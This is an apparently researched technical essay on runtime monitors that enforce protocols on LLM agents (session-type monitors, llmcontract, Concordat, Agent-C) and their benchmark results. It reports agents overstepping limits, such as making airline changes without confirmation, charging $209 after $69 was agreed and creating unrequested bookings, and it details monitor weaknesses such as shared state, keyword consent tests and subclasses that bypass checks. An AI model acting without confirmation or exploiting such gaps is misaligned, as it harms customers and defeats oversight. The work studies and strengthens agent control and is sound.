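Session types were originally a tool for checking programs before they run. The type checker compares each communication step in the code with the type. At an internal choice, the code must send one of the listed messages, with data of the right type. At an external choice, it must handle every listed message and may handle others. Both branches of an if-statement must fit the type, so a program that proposes large refunds but pays small ones immediately would fail the check, even if no test had tried a small refund.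 If the programs on both sides pass against types that are dual to each other, only expected messages occur and neither program gets stuck waiting for the other.

This method doesn't work on a language model. The model's next message comes from numerical weights and random sampling, so there are no branches for a checker to compare with the type. A checker can analyze the code around the model, but that code forwards whatever tool call the model generates, and the name of the call is unknown until runtime.

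The same problem arises with ordinary programs that someone else controls. Jia, Gommerstadt and Pfenning note in *Monitors and Blame Assignment for Higher-Order Session Types* (2016) that an attacker may take over a process after it starts, and that there is often no reason to trust a remote process. The usual remedy is to check the messages instead of the code. *Concordat* (2026), which offers an agent only the tools its protocol currently allows, cites this earlier work on enforcing a session type on an untrusted party.

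### What a session monitor can detect

Bartolo Burlò and colleagues place the monitor on the channel as a proxy and derive it step by step from the session type. For each send in the type, the monitor waits for a message from the monitored program, checks its name and the type of its data, and forwards it. For each receive, it does the same in the other direction. If a check fails, the monitor halts the session and reports which side broke the protocol. It would attribute the violation to the agent if the agent sent `Issue` before `Approved`, and to the environment if a faulty tool server answered `Propose` with an unknown message.

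They considered a passive alternative, in which the trusted server reports each message to the monitor after the fact. This avoids the proxy's delay and keeps the connection open if the monitor crashes. But it exposes the server directly to the untrusted client, whereas the proxy can stop a bad message before the server receives it. It also makes the server responsible for reporting events.

Their first theorem is that these monitors are sound, meaning that any program a monitor blames fails to type-check. So if a well-typed program gets stuck under monitoring, the other side must have sent something wrong.

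Completeness would be the converse, that every ill-typed program has some run in which the monitor blames it. Bartolo Burlò and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind can be both sound and complete, except for the trivial protocol `end`. The proof has two cases:

- Suppose the protocol starts with a send. A program that does nothing is ill-typed, so a complete monitor must reject it, and must do so without having received any message. But then it would also reject a correct program that was just about to send.
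- Suppose the protocol starts with a receive, such as `?{Approved, Refused}`, and a program has no code for `Refused`. The monitor can interact with this program only through `Approved`. A correct program could behave identically in that case, so any monitor that rejects the incomplete program also rejects the correct one.

Bartolo Burlò and colleagues do prove the weaker result that every ill-typed program without unreachable code has at least one run in which the session gets stuck and the environment is not at fault. The monitor reports a violation only if the cause is a message with the wrong name or data type. Otherwise it waits, for example because the program has ended early or because both sides are waiting to receive. An explicit end-of-session signal would reveal some of these failures. They reject timeouts because a timeout would also flag a program that is slow but correct. A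 deadline written into the protocol would avoid this objection.

These theorems are about programs, whereas a shop mostly cares about individual runs. A language model agent is ill-typed for almost any protocol, because sampling leaves some probability on almost every tool call, so learning that the agent could break the protocol in some run is not very useful. The monitor's mechanism still applies to individual runs. It forwards a message only if the type allows it at that point, so a premature `Issue` never reaches the payment system, and a run that follows the protocol goes through unchanged. The monitor does not detect an agent that gets an approval and then never pays, which is the same limit as for response obligations.

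The basic types also cannot express a rule such as "at most 100 euros". *STMonitor*, the group's tool for generating monitors in Scala, lets authors attach conditions to the values in a message. The monitor checks these conditions at run time, while the type checker ignores them.

### Whom to blame when programs start other programs

Assigning blame is simple with two parties, but Jia and colleagues study a harder setting, in which programs start other programs and send each other new channels. They assume that the message queues and the monitor can be trusted, and that an attacker can replace any process's code but cannot guess the names of channels the process did not already have.

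Jia and colleagues put monitors at the ends of the queues, where they can check each message before it enters. They chose this position because a proxy receives a message only after it has travelled through a queue, when it may be unable to identify which of several programs sent it. A monitor inside each program's own machine would have the same problem, and the other programs would have no reason to trust its alarms.

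The monitor also records which process started which. When a process sends a bad message, the monitor blames that process and all its ancestors. In one example, a photo app needs the user's permission each time it takes a picture. In one attack, the app starts a process that presents a forged permission. In another, the app has a genuine permission, but an attacker takes over the process that should deliver it. The monitor blames the app and its child process in both cases, because it cannot observe what happened inside either process.

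Jia and colleagues prove that at least one process in the blamed set was compromised, and that the monitor does not change a system's behaviour when no process is compromised. They only conjecture that the set is as small as possible. If a refund agent delegates payment to a second agent that pays too early, the blamed set would contain both agents, which seems a sensible place to start an investigation. But the set could omit the original cause, such as a customer who sends a well-typed message whose text persuades the agent to skip a step.

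### llmcontract

Christian Bartolo Burlò has since applied this theory to language model agents in *llmcontract*, a Python library distributed as the package `llmsessioncontract`. It uses the notation in the table above, without data types. The library's main example is a flight booking:

`!SearchFlights.?FlightResults.!PresentOptions.?UserApproval.!BookFlight.?BookingConfirmation.end`

A parser reads the string, and a compiler turns it into a finite-state machine whose transitions depend only on the direction and name of each event. For each event, the monitor can return four results, including `Ok` if the event fits the protocol and `Violation` if it doesn't. After a violation, the monitor returns `Blocked` for every later event, so one premature attempt ends the session even if nothing was booked.

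The fourth result, `Unrecognized`, deals with natural language. The library does not interpret text, so the application has to classify a reply such as "yes, the early one" as `UserApproval`. If it cannot tell what the user meant, it can report the event as unrecognized. The monitor then stays in the same state, and the agent can ask again.

There is a separate version for LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. LangChain's *Custom middleware* describes two ways for a developer to add code to the agent loop: hooks that run at fixed points, and hooks that wrap each model call or tool call. llmcontract wraps the tool calls. Here the developer writes the state machine out directly instead of using the string notation:

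| State | Event that leads to the next state | Who reports it (version 0.3.1) |
|---|---|---|
| idle | the agent calls `search` | middleware |
| searching | `search` returns | middleware |
| results | the agent presents the options | application |
| presented | the user approves | application |
| approved | the agent calls `book` | middleware |
| booking | `book` returns | middleware |
| done | none | |

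If the agent calls `book` in the state `results`, the machine has no matching transition. A function supplied by the developer then handles the violation, and can log it, raise an error, or return an error message to the model.

The protection differs considerably between the two kinds of event. Tool calls have to pass through the middleware, so for them it acts like the proxy in the theory. For presentation and approval, the monitor relies on the application's reports, as in the passive design that Bartolo Burlò and colleagues decided against. The soundness theorem also doesn't cover a state machine that a developer wrote by hand, which may contain mistakes.

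The machine checks only names, so by itself it cannot match a payment to the proposal that the supervisor approved. A developer can attach a guard, a condition on the call's arguments, to any transition. But the saved protocol state contains only the current state's name and a list of past event names, so the developer would have to store the approved proposal number elsewhere.

### Three small studies

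Bartolo Burlò's LangChain forum post, *Built llmsessioncontract on AgentMiddleware*, reports a test of the booking protocol with three Claude models. Each model attempted each of 10 tasks twice, for 60 runs in total.

| Model | Violation rate | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0 of 20 |

The evidence that stronger models follow protocols better consists of only five runs. A 95% confidence interval for 0 violations in 20 runs extends to about 17%, so Opus could have the same violation rate as Haiku. Repeating the same 10 tasks also gives less information than running 20 different ones. The violation rates don't show whether enforcement led to more correct bookings.

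A second study partly supports the opposite conclusion. In 90 runs, the same three models controlled a web browser through Playwright MCP, a server that gives agents browser tools. Bartolo Burlò took two rules from the server's documentation: take a snapshot of the page before interacting with it, and interact only with elements listed in that snapshot. Agents broke the first rule in 9% of runs and the second in 29%.

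The forum post's summary, that larger models take more shortcuts, is true of only one of the rules. Opus skipped the snapshot 13% of the time but used it properly when it took one. Haiku took the snapshot reliably, then ignored it 57% of the time. If the runs were divided evenly, each model had 30, and Opus's 13% is four runs. I would not draw a general conclusion about model size from either study, and newer Claude models have since come out.

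The third data set is much larger. Bartolo Burlò replayed recorded conversations from τ²-bench through the monitor and checked the benchmark's rule that the agent must get the user's confirmation before it changes the database. Of 1,755 conversations that the benchmark had scored as passing, 11 (0.6%) broke this rule. The low rate suggests that this mistake is rare among successful runs, though the exact count depends on how the replay recognizes a confirmation in free text.

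### Faults found in review

A detailed reply to the forum post identified several problems in version 0.3.1, and Bartolo Burlò fixed the main ones in version 0.4.0.

**Lost state.** The first version kept the protocol state in an ordinary Python object that LangChain's checkpoints did not include. The library was meant for agents that pause for a human decision and resume later from a checkpoint, as LangChain agents often do. After a restart, the monitor would return to `idle` and reject a booking the user had just approved. The new version stores the state and past events in the checkpoint. Since version 0.4.1, the string-based monitor can also save its trace and rebuild its state by replaying it, as *llmcontract* documents.

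**Shared state.** If an application used one middleware object for several conversations at once, those conversations shared one state machine. One customer's approval could move the machine to `approved` and let another customer's booking through. This is more dangerous than the first fault because it can allow a forbidden call rather than block a permitted one. Storing the state in the checkpoint fixes this too, because the checkpoint belongs to a single conversation.

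A similar problem may occur within one conversation. If the model requests two payments in the same turn, and the framework starts both before it saves the result of either, both checks would read the state `approved` and both payments would go through. The forum discussion does not cover this case, which would be worth testing before using the library for refunds.

In version 0.3.1, the application had to ask the user for approval and then report `UserApproval` to the monitor. Forgetting to report it was fairly harmless, because the booking stayed blocked. Reporting an approval without asking the user was a worse error. In version 0.4.0, a developer can mark the approval transition as an interrupt. The middleware then pauses the agent when the state machine reaches the state before that transition, and the run continues only when the application supplies an answer.

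According to the library's documentation, the application cannot skip this gate, which is true of the pause, but the application still supplies the answer. The documentation's example resumes the run with `UserApproval` as soon as the pause occurs, without asking a person. A shop would need to connect the answer to something the application cannot produce by itself, such as a decision recorded in the supervisor's account. Another forum reply asked for the log to show exactly what the user saw and who approved it, which the event names alone do not record.

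The interrupt takes effect just before the next model call, after any tool calls from the turn that led to the pause have already run. For flights this is intended, since the search has to finish before the user can choose. A premature `book` call in that same turn should also be safe, because the state machine has no transition for it. The delay matters for tools that the protocol leaves unrestricted.

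LangChain's approval middleware pauses after the model has proposed a tool call. The forum respondent preferred llmcontract's earlier pause because the model cannot form its next action until the user agrees, and also argued that a later pause could let a booking through. I don't find the second argument convincing, because LangChain specifies that the after-model hook runs before any tools are called. The later pause is also better for refunds in one respect, because the supervisor can see the actual amount and account. With llmcontract's interrupt, the model writes these arguments after the approval, so the shop would still need a guard that compares them with what the supervisor approved.

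**Mistyped event names.** The application answers an interrupt with the name of an event in plain text. If the name is mistyped, no transition matches, and the run gets stuck without an explanation. The reply recommended defining the valid answers in advance and raising an error for any other. For a payment, this fault is safe in that no money moves, but the customer would be left waiting for a refund that the supervisor had already approved.

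## Concordat: offering only the tools that are allowed now

llmcontract checks a tool call after the model has written it. Concordat, also a Python library, acts earlier as well: on each turn, it leaves the tools that the protocol currently forbids out of the model's list. Milad Sikaroudi, an independent researcher, describes the library in *Concordat* and tests it on airline customers who refuse to confirm their requests.

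### Typestate and the refund class

Concordat builds on typestate, an idea that Strom and Yemini introduced in 1986. An ordinary type has a fixed list of operations that an object supports, while with typestate the list depends on the object's current state. *Foundations of Typestate-Oriented Programming* (Garcia, Tanter and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of a file. A program can open a closed file but cannot read it. Once the file is open, the program can close it, or read until it reaches the end, but cannot open it again. A typestate checker follows these changes through the code, so it can reject a program before it runs if the program closes the same file twice. The paper also describes a mixed system that inserts runtime checks wherever the checker cannot prove that the code is safe, but with a language model every check has to happen at run time.

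In Concordat, an agent is a Python class and its tools are methods. Above each method, the developer writes the state in which the model may call it and the state that follows. For example, the line above `propose_refund` is `@tool(when="verified", then="awaiting_approval")`. The library assembles the protocol from these lines as soon as Python defines the class. Sikaroudi's own example happens to be a refund agent:

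| State | Allowed action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | `verify_identity` | verified if the check succeeds, otherwise denied |
| verified | `propose_refund` | awaiting_approval |
| awaiting_approval | `approve_refund` (a human decides) | refunded or denied |
| refunded, denied | none | |

This class has no `issue_refund` tool. "Refunded" is only the name of a state, and the application has to pay the customer when the session reaches that state. If a shop wants the model to request the payment, it can add an `approved` state in which `issue_refund` is the only tool.

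Formally, a protocol is a tuple P = (S, A, s₀, F, δ). S is a finite set of states, A a finite set of actions, s₀ the initial state and F the set of final states. The transition relation δ: S × A → 2^S gives the set of states that an action can lead to. For instance, δ(start, `verify_identity`) = {verified, denied}, and the method's return value determines which one the session enters. The allowed actions in a state s are those for which δ(s, a) has a value. Concordat accepts a protocol only if it meets five conditions:

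1. There is at least one final state.
2. Final states allow no actions.
3. Every allowed action leads to at least one state.
4. Every state is reachable from s₀.
5. Every state can reach a final state.

The fifth condition rules out dead ends, which are especially harmful in a system that withholds tools. Suppose a developer adds a fraud check that moves suspicious refunds to an `on_hold` state but forgets to add a way out of it. The model would then have no tools, and the customer would get neither a refund nor a refusal. Concordat rejects this class and names `on_hold` in the error message.

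A session may never reach a final state, even if a path to one exists. If a refusal led back to `verified`, the agent and the supervisor could alternate between proposals and refusals indefinitely, and the protocol would still meet all five conditions. The model can also stop calling tools. Concordat reports how each run ended, with statuses such as `done`, `waiting` and `out_of_budget`, so the application can at least detect an unfinished session. The application could detect a missing refund notice this way if a notification tool were the only way from the payment to a final state.

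### One turn of the model

Suppose the customer has passed the identity check, so the session is in `verified`. The next turn goes as follows:

1. Concordat computes the allowed actions and sends the model the conversation with only one tool, `propose_refund`.
2. The model replies with text or with a single call, because Concordat turns off parallel tool calls. Each call therefore meets the state that the previous one left behind, which prevents the double payment that might get past llmcontract.
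3. If the model names a different tool anyway, or supplies invalid arguments, Concordat returns an error and does not run the method. The state stays the same.
4. If the call is valid, the method runs and the session moves to `awaiting_approval`. The result that goes back to the model ends with the actions now allowed.

Concordat also deducts each response's tokens and each tool call from a budget, which in the example is 50,000 tokens and ten calls. The run stops when either reaches zero. If the agent delegates work to another agent, Concordat takes the second agent's allowance out of the first agent's budget, so they cannot both use it. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative allowances, so an agent could increase its own budget by delegating. Sikaroudi fixed this in version 0.0.4.

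On the next turn, the model can request only `approve_refund`. A function in the application, called the approver, receives a question such as "Refund $40?" and returns the decision. As with llmcontract, the shop has to connect this function to a person and write its own check that the amounts in `approve_refund` and `propose_refund` match.

### Side effects of withholding tools

In Concordat's first live run, the model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on the list. Sikaroudi then added an explanation to the system prompt and listed the allowed actions in each tool result. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, reports similar confusion from building the agent Manus and advises against changing the tool list during a task. Ji also advises against it because tool definitions usually come near the start of the prompt, and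 changing them prevents the provider from reusing cached processing of everything that follows.

Manus therefore keeps the full list in the prompt and blocks forbidden tool names during generation. OpenAI's *Function calling* documents a setting with a similar effect, `allowed_tools`, which restricts the model to a subset of an unchanged list. At least with OpenAI's models, this setting looks like a better fit for Concordat than removing the tool definitions, since the protocol would stay the same.

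None of these methods helps the model choose well among the allowed tools. *ToolMenuBench* (2026), which compares ways of filtering tool lists, notes that a tool whose preconditions hold may still be irrelevant or premature. Concordat would offer `propose_refund` to every verified customer, including one who only wants to know when a parcel will arrive.

Withholding tools also depends on knowing the correct state. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on banking tasks that required them to verify the customer before changing anything. One agent had a state machine that inferred the current phase of the conversation and offered only that phase's tools. When it inferred the wrong phase, the agent could make an unauthorized change. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, this agent made unauthorized changes in 4.4%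 of tasks and succeeded in 20%, compared with 4.3% and 46% for an agent without the state machine.

Lim and colleagues then gave an agent all of its tools and intercepted any change it requested before a successful verification. None of the agent's 467 changes came before verification, and task success was 49%. The state machine had also added instructions, a task queue and forced retries, so the shorter tool list may not be the main reason the agent completed fewer tasks with it. The result is still good evidence for checking each call, which Concordat also does. The refund class avoids the problem of inferring phases because the return value of `verify_identity` sets the state. In the airline experiment below, however, Concordat has to infer the state from what the customer writes.

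### Subclasses that skip steps

A company might have one team write a compliant `RefundAgent` and let other teams extend it. In ordinary Python, a subclass could add a method that goes straight to `refunded`. Liskov and Wing argued in 1994 that objects of a subtype should behave like those of the supertype as far as any program using the supertype can tell. Concordat applies a version of this idea to protocols, with three requirements for a subclass:

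- its final states are all final states of the parent
- if one deletes the new actions from any of its runs, the parent allows the remaining sequence
- whenever it enters one of the parent's states, the parent could also be in that state at that point.

To check the last two, Concordat explores the subclass's states and records the set K of states the parent could be in for each one. Actions shared with the parent update K according to the parent's protocol, while new actions leave K unchanged.

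For example, a subclass `FastRefundAgent` might add a tool, `instant_refund`, that leads from `start` to `refunded`. At first K = {start}. The parent has no `instant_refund`, so K is still {start} after the call, but the subclass is now in `refunded`. Because `refunded` is one of the parent's states but is not in K, Concordat rejects the subclass. The error message lists the three steps that the parent requires before `refunded`.

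By contrast, suppose a subclass inserts a fraud check between verification and proposal. After `verify_identity` succeeds, K = {verified}. The new action `check_fraud` leads to a new state, `checked`, and leaves K unchanged. Then `propose_refund` changes K to {awaiting_approval} and moves the subclass to `awaiting_approval` too, so Concordat accepts it.

The check is seriously limited because it compares only the names of states and actions, not what the methods do. If `instant_refund` led from `start` back to `start`, K would be {start} both before and after, and the class would pass even if the method paid the customer immediately. Concordat requires human steps to stay human in every subclass, but this doesn't help if another method can pay without them. A reviewer still has to read every new method, or the payment server has to require proof of approval.

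### Airline customers who refuse to say yes

The airline policy in τ-bench requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. Sikaroudi tested the benchmark's standard agent with and without a two-state protocol on all 50 airline tasks. In `chatting`, the agent has no tools that change the database. A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moves the session to `confirmed`, where those tools are available, and any other customer message returns it to `chatting`.

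The benchmark's simulated customers normally agree when the agent asks. With Claude Haiku 5.5 and these cooperative customers, both agents passed 44 of 50 tasks, and neither broke the confirmation rule. (That run used a looser test, which also accepted "go ahead". Under the strict test, one of the Concordat agent's changes would count as unconfirmed.)

Sikaroudi then told every simulated customer to push back the first time the agent asked for confirmation, with a reply such as "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if the agent asked again. An agent could still complete every task by asking twice.

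| Model | Agent | Task-runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| gpt-4.1 | standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

The Haiku figures combine three runs and exclude tasks that either agent failed to finish because of an API quota. Fisher's exact test gives p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the difference in violations with Haiku and p = 1 × 10⁻⁴ with gpt-4.1. The Haiku test treats repeated runs of the same task as independent, while the gpt-4.1 test uses each task once.

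The zeros are less informative than these p-values make them look. The metric counts a change as unconfirmed if the customer's latest message contains no explicit yes, and Concordat uses the same test to withhold the tools, so its agent could only score zero. The informative result is how often the standard agent broke the rule. Sikaroudi read the customer messages before 49 of the flagged changes. In 47 cases, the customer had pushed back or sent something that confirmed nothing, such as a user ID. In the other two, the customer had said "go ahead".

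In one gpt-4.1 conversation, a customer who wanted to downgrade a family's flights pushed back, and the standard agent created a new booking that the customer never asked for. The Concordat agent explained that it needed a clear yes, got one, and made the correct change.

Every customer in the experiment was told to push back, so the 23% and 26% rates don't estimate how often this happens in practice. Bartolo Burlò's replay found the same mistake in only 0.6% of passing τ²-bench conversations, where customers had no such instruction. The experiment also tested one domain, and gpt-4.1 dates from April 2025.

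### Lost tasks and transfers to a human

With Haiku, the Concordat agent passed seven fewer task-runs than the standard agent. McNemar's exact test, which compares the runs that only one agent passed (13 for the standard agent and 6 for Concordat), gives p = 0.17. This is weak evidence that enforcement does not lower the pass rate, because a 95% confidence interval would include a drop of roughly 12 percentage points.

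The transcripts explain most of the difference. In 11 of the 13 runs that only the standard agent passed, the Concordat agent transferred the customer to a human after repeated refusals. It had no tool for making the change, and the transfer ended the session with the database unchanged. The standard agent made the change without getting a yes, and the benchmark counted the run as a pass. If those 11 passes counted as failures, as they would under Kamath and colleagues' utility measure, the standard agent would have at most 101 passes against Concordat's 105.

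The benchmark often misses this kind of violation. In the first Haiku run, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full reward. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that none of τ²-bench's retail assertions checks whether a confirmation was valid. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 conversations with perfect reward, though some were as minor as doing arithmetic without the required calculator. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a language model flagged 63 full-reward airline conversations, and manual analysis confirmed 60 of them. In one of the confirmed cases, the customer agreed to $69 and the agent charged $209.

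Enforcement can raise task success when the violations it blocks would have corrupted the database. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, improved results on τ²-bench's airline tasks by blocking errors such as ineligible cancellations, so the agent could replan and still finish correctly. But when an agent makes a change without the required confirmation, the database usually still ends up as the customer wanted. Blocking that change doesn't raise the benchmark score, and can turn a pass into a failure if the agent gives up.

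Sikaroudi responded by extending the Concordat agent's instructions. If a customer pushes back, the agent should explain that it needs a yes, describe the change again and repeat the question, rather than treat the pushback as consent or transfer the customer to a human. With gpt-4.1, the Concordat agent then passed 22 tasks and the standard agent passed 20 (p = 0.80). The Concordat agent transferred 7 customers, compared with 11 for the standard agent. But the model and the instructions changed at the same time, so this does not show that the new instructions helped. A rate limit also forced about two thirds of the gpt-4.1 tasks to be rerun later. It would be useful to test the standard agent with the same instructions but without the protocol, since a better prompt might prevent some of its violations.

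### A keyword as a test of consent

The protocol can't be more reliable than the test that produces its events, and a keyword is a poor test of consent. Sikaroudi notes that the test would accept "yes, but not that one". It would also accept a yes to an unrelated question, such as whether the customer's email address is still correct. Either answer makes every database-changing tool available, with any arguments, until the customer's next message. But if a customer agrees by saying "sure, do that", the tools stay hidden and the agent has to ask again.

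The experiment was unlikely to reveal these errors because its customers had instructions that real customers don't. The added instruction told them never to use the word "yes" while pushing back, and to begin their reply with "Yes" when they agreed.

For deployment, Sikaroudi recommends a structured confirmation such as a button. If the button displayed the exact change and the application stored those details, the tool could check its arguments against them before running. Approval of a $69 charge would then not permit a $209 charge.

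## Agent-C: checking rules while the tool call is generated

Concordat's protocol state is only a name, so the application has to check that a payment matches the approved proposal. Agent-C, published by Kamath and colleagues in December 2025, records the arguments and result of every call, and its rules can compare them. While the model is still producing its reply, Agent-C also discards any call that would break a rule and makes the model generate another.

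### Constrained generation and satisfiability solving

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software picks one. In constrained generation, the software first excludes the tokens that cannot continue a valid text. For example, when the model is about to write the value of `amount`, which has to be a number, the software can exclude every token that starts with a letter. Agent-C uses a form of constrained generation that can also backtrack, deleting the latest tokens back to a chosen point, such as the start of an argument, and generating again from there.

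Agent-C uses Z3, a satisfiability solver that can handle formulas about numbers and text. A satisfiability solver tries to find values that make a formula true, or to show that none exist. For whole numbers, "x > 3 and x < 5" is satisfiable (x = 4), but "x > 3 and x < 4" is not.

In Agent-C's formulas, the unknown is the rest of the run. Agent-C translates the trace τ, including the proposed call, and the rules Ψ into logic, and Z3 determines whether

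⟦τ⟧ ∧ ⟦Ψ⟧

is satisfiable. It is satisfiable if at least one continuation of the trace obeys all the rules. In terms of the three verdicts of Bauer and colleagues, a call passes if the verdict after it is "satisfied" or "undecided".

### The rule language

Agent-C's language has five basic rules. P and P′ are tools, and φ₁ and φ₂ are conditions on their arguments.

| Rule | Meaning | On the refund agent |
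|---|---|---|
| forall(P, φ₁) | every call to P meets φ₁ | no refund exceeds 100 euros |
| exists(P, φ₁) | some call to P meets φ₁ | the agent checks the customer's identity at some point |
| before(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂) | every call to P that meets φ₁ comes after a call to P′ that meets φ₂ | an approval precedes every payment |
| after(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂) | a call to P′ that meets φ₂ follows every call to P that meets φ₁ | a notice follows every payment |
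| seq(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂) | a call to P and a later call to P′ both occur | negated: the agent never pays the same proposal twice |

Authors can combine these rules with "and", "or" and "not". The approval rule for refunds could be

```
before(
  issue_refund(proposal=p), True,
  f:approve_refund(proposal=q), p == q && output(f) == "approved"
)
```

`True` means that the rule applies to every payment, and `output(f)` is the result of the earlier call. In logic, the rule is

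∀t. (call t is issue_refund(p)) ⇒ ∃t′ < t. (call t′ is approve_refund(q) ∧ p = q ∧ its result is "approved").

Under the temporal formula from the start, one approval covered every later refund. Here, each payment needs an approval of its own proposal. The rule still allows the agent to pay proposal 17 twice after one approval, so the shop should add

`~seq(issue_refund(proposal=p), True, issue_refund(proposal=q), p == q)`

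where `~` means "not".

Rules can refer to the results of past calls but not of future calls. An `after` rule can therefore require a call to the notification tool with the right order number, but it cannot require that the call succeed.

### Why the order's owner is not in the trace

τ-bench's retail agent has to identify the customer, by email address or by name and zip code, before it reads an order. For email, the rule that Kamath and colleagues wrote looks like this in shortened form:

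```
before(
  get_order_details(order_id=o), True,
  f:find_user_id_by_email(email=.*),
  state(order_belongs_to(o)) == output(f)
)
```

The full rule also requires that the search found a user and that the order exists. The pattern `.*` accepts any email address. Adding a similar rule with "or" also allows identification by name and zip code.

Agent-C needs the identity of the order's owner to check this rule. The trace contains the user ID that the search returned and the order number in the proposed call, but it may not contain the owner before the first lookup. The lookup could reveal the owner, but only by disclosing the order that the rule is meant to protect. Agent-C therefore reads the owner from the shop's database, through a read-only function supplied by the tool's developer, and records the value with the call.

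In one test, a customer, Sophia Hernandez, passed the identity check and requested a refund for a laptop from Ethan Thomas's order. An agent under AgentSpec, an earlier system that enforces hand-written rules on agent actions, tried to open the order. Agent-C rejected the lookup, and its agent eventually transferred the customer to a human.

### From a partial call to a released one

With an open-weight model, whose token probabilities are available, Agent-C works as follows:

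1. The model generates the tool's name and then the arguments, one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C backtracks to the start of that argument.
2. When the call has all its required arguments, Agent-C runs the read-only functions that the rules need for this tool.
3. Agent-C adds the call and these values to the trace and runs Z3.
4. If Z3 finds the formula satisfiable, the tool runs and its result goes into the trace.
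5. Otherwise, Agent-C backtracks to the tool's name and resamples, with penalties that discourage the model from repeating the same violation.
6. If every attempt fails, Agent-C adds an error message to the prompt, which the model can use on its next turn.

In the published algorithm, only the type check applies to an unfinished call. Z3 runs once the arguments are complete, so the model may generate a whole call that was forbidden from its first token. Z3 has a two-minute time limit, and a timeout blocks the call because only the result "satisfiable" releases it.

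In one benchmark task, a customer named Aarav Anderson wanted to exchange two tea kettles. The agent, running on the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, first called `get_order_details`. Agent-C rejected the call because no search had come before it and no later event could fix that. On its next turn, the model searched for the customer by name and zip code, and then completed the exchange.

For closed models such as Claude and GPT-5, Agent-C waits for the complete call and applies the same checks. If the call fails them, Agent-C discards it and resends the whole prompt. Kamath and colleagues ran Claude at temperature 0, which makes outputs nearly deterministic, so resending an unchanged prompt would often produce the same call. When a retry produces a different call, the error message is probably a large part of the reason.

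Agent-C blocks the same violations with or without backtracking, but backtracking seems to help the agent finish its tasks. With Qwen3-8B, the agent completed 42.1% of retail tasks in compliance with the policy with backtracking and 36.5% without it. On airline tasks, the figures were 39.3% and 36.7%.

Filtering one step at a time also changes how often different compliant runs occur. In *Stateful CARS*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) point out that such filtering ignores how likely the model is to stay within the rules afterwards. Suppose an agent starts with action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, and both are allowed. Without a filter, only 1% of runs that start with A would comply, while all runs that start with B would, so about 8% of compliant runs would start with A. With the filter, 90% of runs still start with A. This breaks no rule, but it can lead the agent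 into situations where the monitor rejects most of what the agent tries. Shihab and colleagues give an exact correction, but the computation it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the run, and in a pilot test it did not improve the agent's task results.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Kamath and colleagues prove two theorems. The first is that if a trace complies with the rules, meaning that some continuation of it obeys them all, then it still complies after Agent-C releases a tool call. The second is that every run that ends normally satisfies all the rules.

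Agent-C can therefore prevent violations of safety properties such as "no refund before approval". Response obligations, such as sending a notice after a refund, are harder to enforce. When the model replies with plain text instead of a tool call, Agent-C checks whether the trace could end there. If the agent has paid a refund but sent no notice, the run ends in an error state, which the second theorem does not cover. The shop learns of the problem, but the customer still has no notice. The formal model also treats any text reply as the end of a run, although a customer conversation contains many replies. A shop that uses `after` rules would have to decide which reply counts as the end.

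Another weakness is that Z3 accepts any logically possible continuation, even one that depends on someone else's action. Suppose a shop also requires a payment after every proposal. After each refusal by the supervisor, Z3 can still find a future in which the supervisor approves, so Agent-C lets the session continue even if that approval never comes. This example supports Xiao and colleagues' criticism that Agent-C does not separate assumptions about the environment from the agent's own duties. They also object that Agent-C relies on token-level control of the model, but only the version for open-weight models does.

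The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Every action that matters goes through a tool call that Agent-C checks.
- The read-only functions return correct values, and Z3 is right whenever it answers "satisfiable".
- No other process changes the tools' data.

Kamath and colleagues state the last assumption explicitly, but it is unrealistic for most shops. For instance, a warehouse could ship an order after Agent-C reads its status as "pending" but before the agent cancels it. The cancellation tool should therefore check the status again in the same database transaction that cancels the order.

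### Results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. They added 17 adversarial tasks in each domain, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules. Over all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The starting rates differed greatly between the two domains. The next table covers only the ordinary tasks, and its utility figures count only compliant completions.

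| Tasks | Model | Conformance without Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Retail | GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Airline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Average utility across both domains rose from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5, according to Kamath and colleagues' ICLR 2026 abstract. The abstract of the December version gives higher figures that do not match the paper's tables, such as 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude.

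It is unclear whether Agent-C raised ordinary task success. Without it, Claude completed the task and followed the rules in 76.5% of retail cases, and broke a rule in another 7.0%. It may also have completed the task in some or all of the cases where it broke a rule, so its task success was between 76.5% and 83.5%. With Agent-C, task success was 80.5%, which is within that range.

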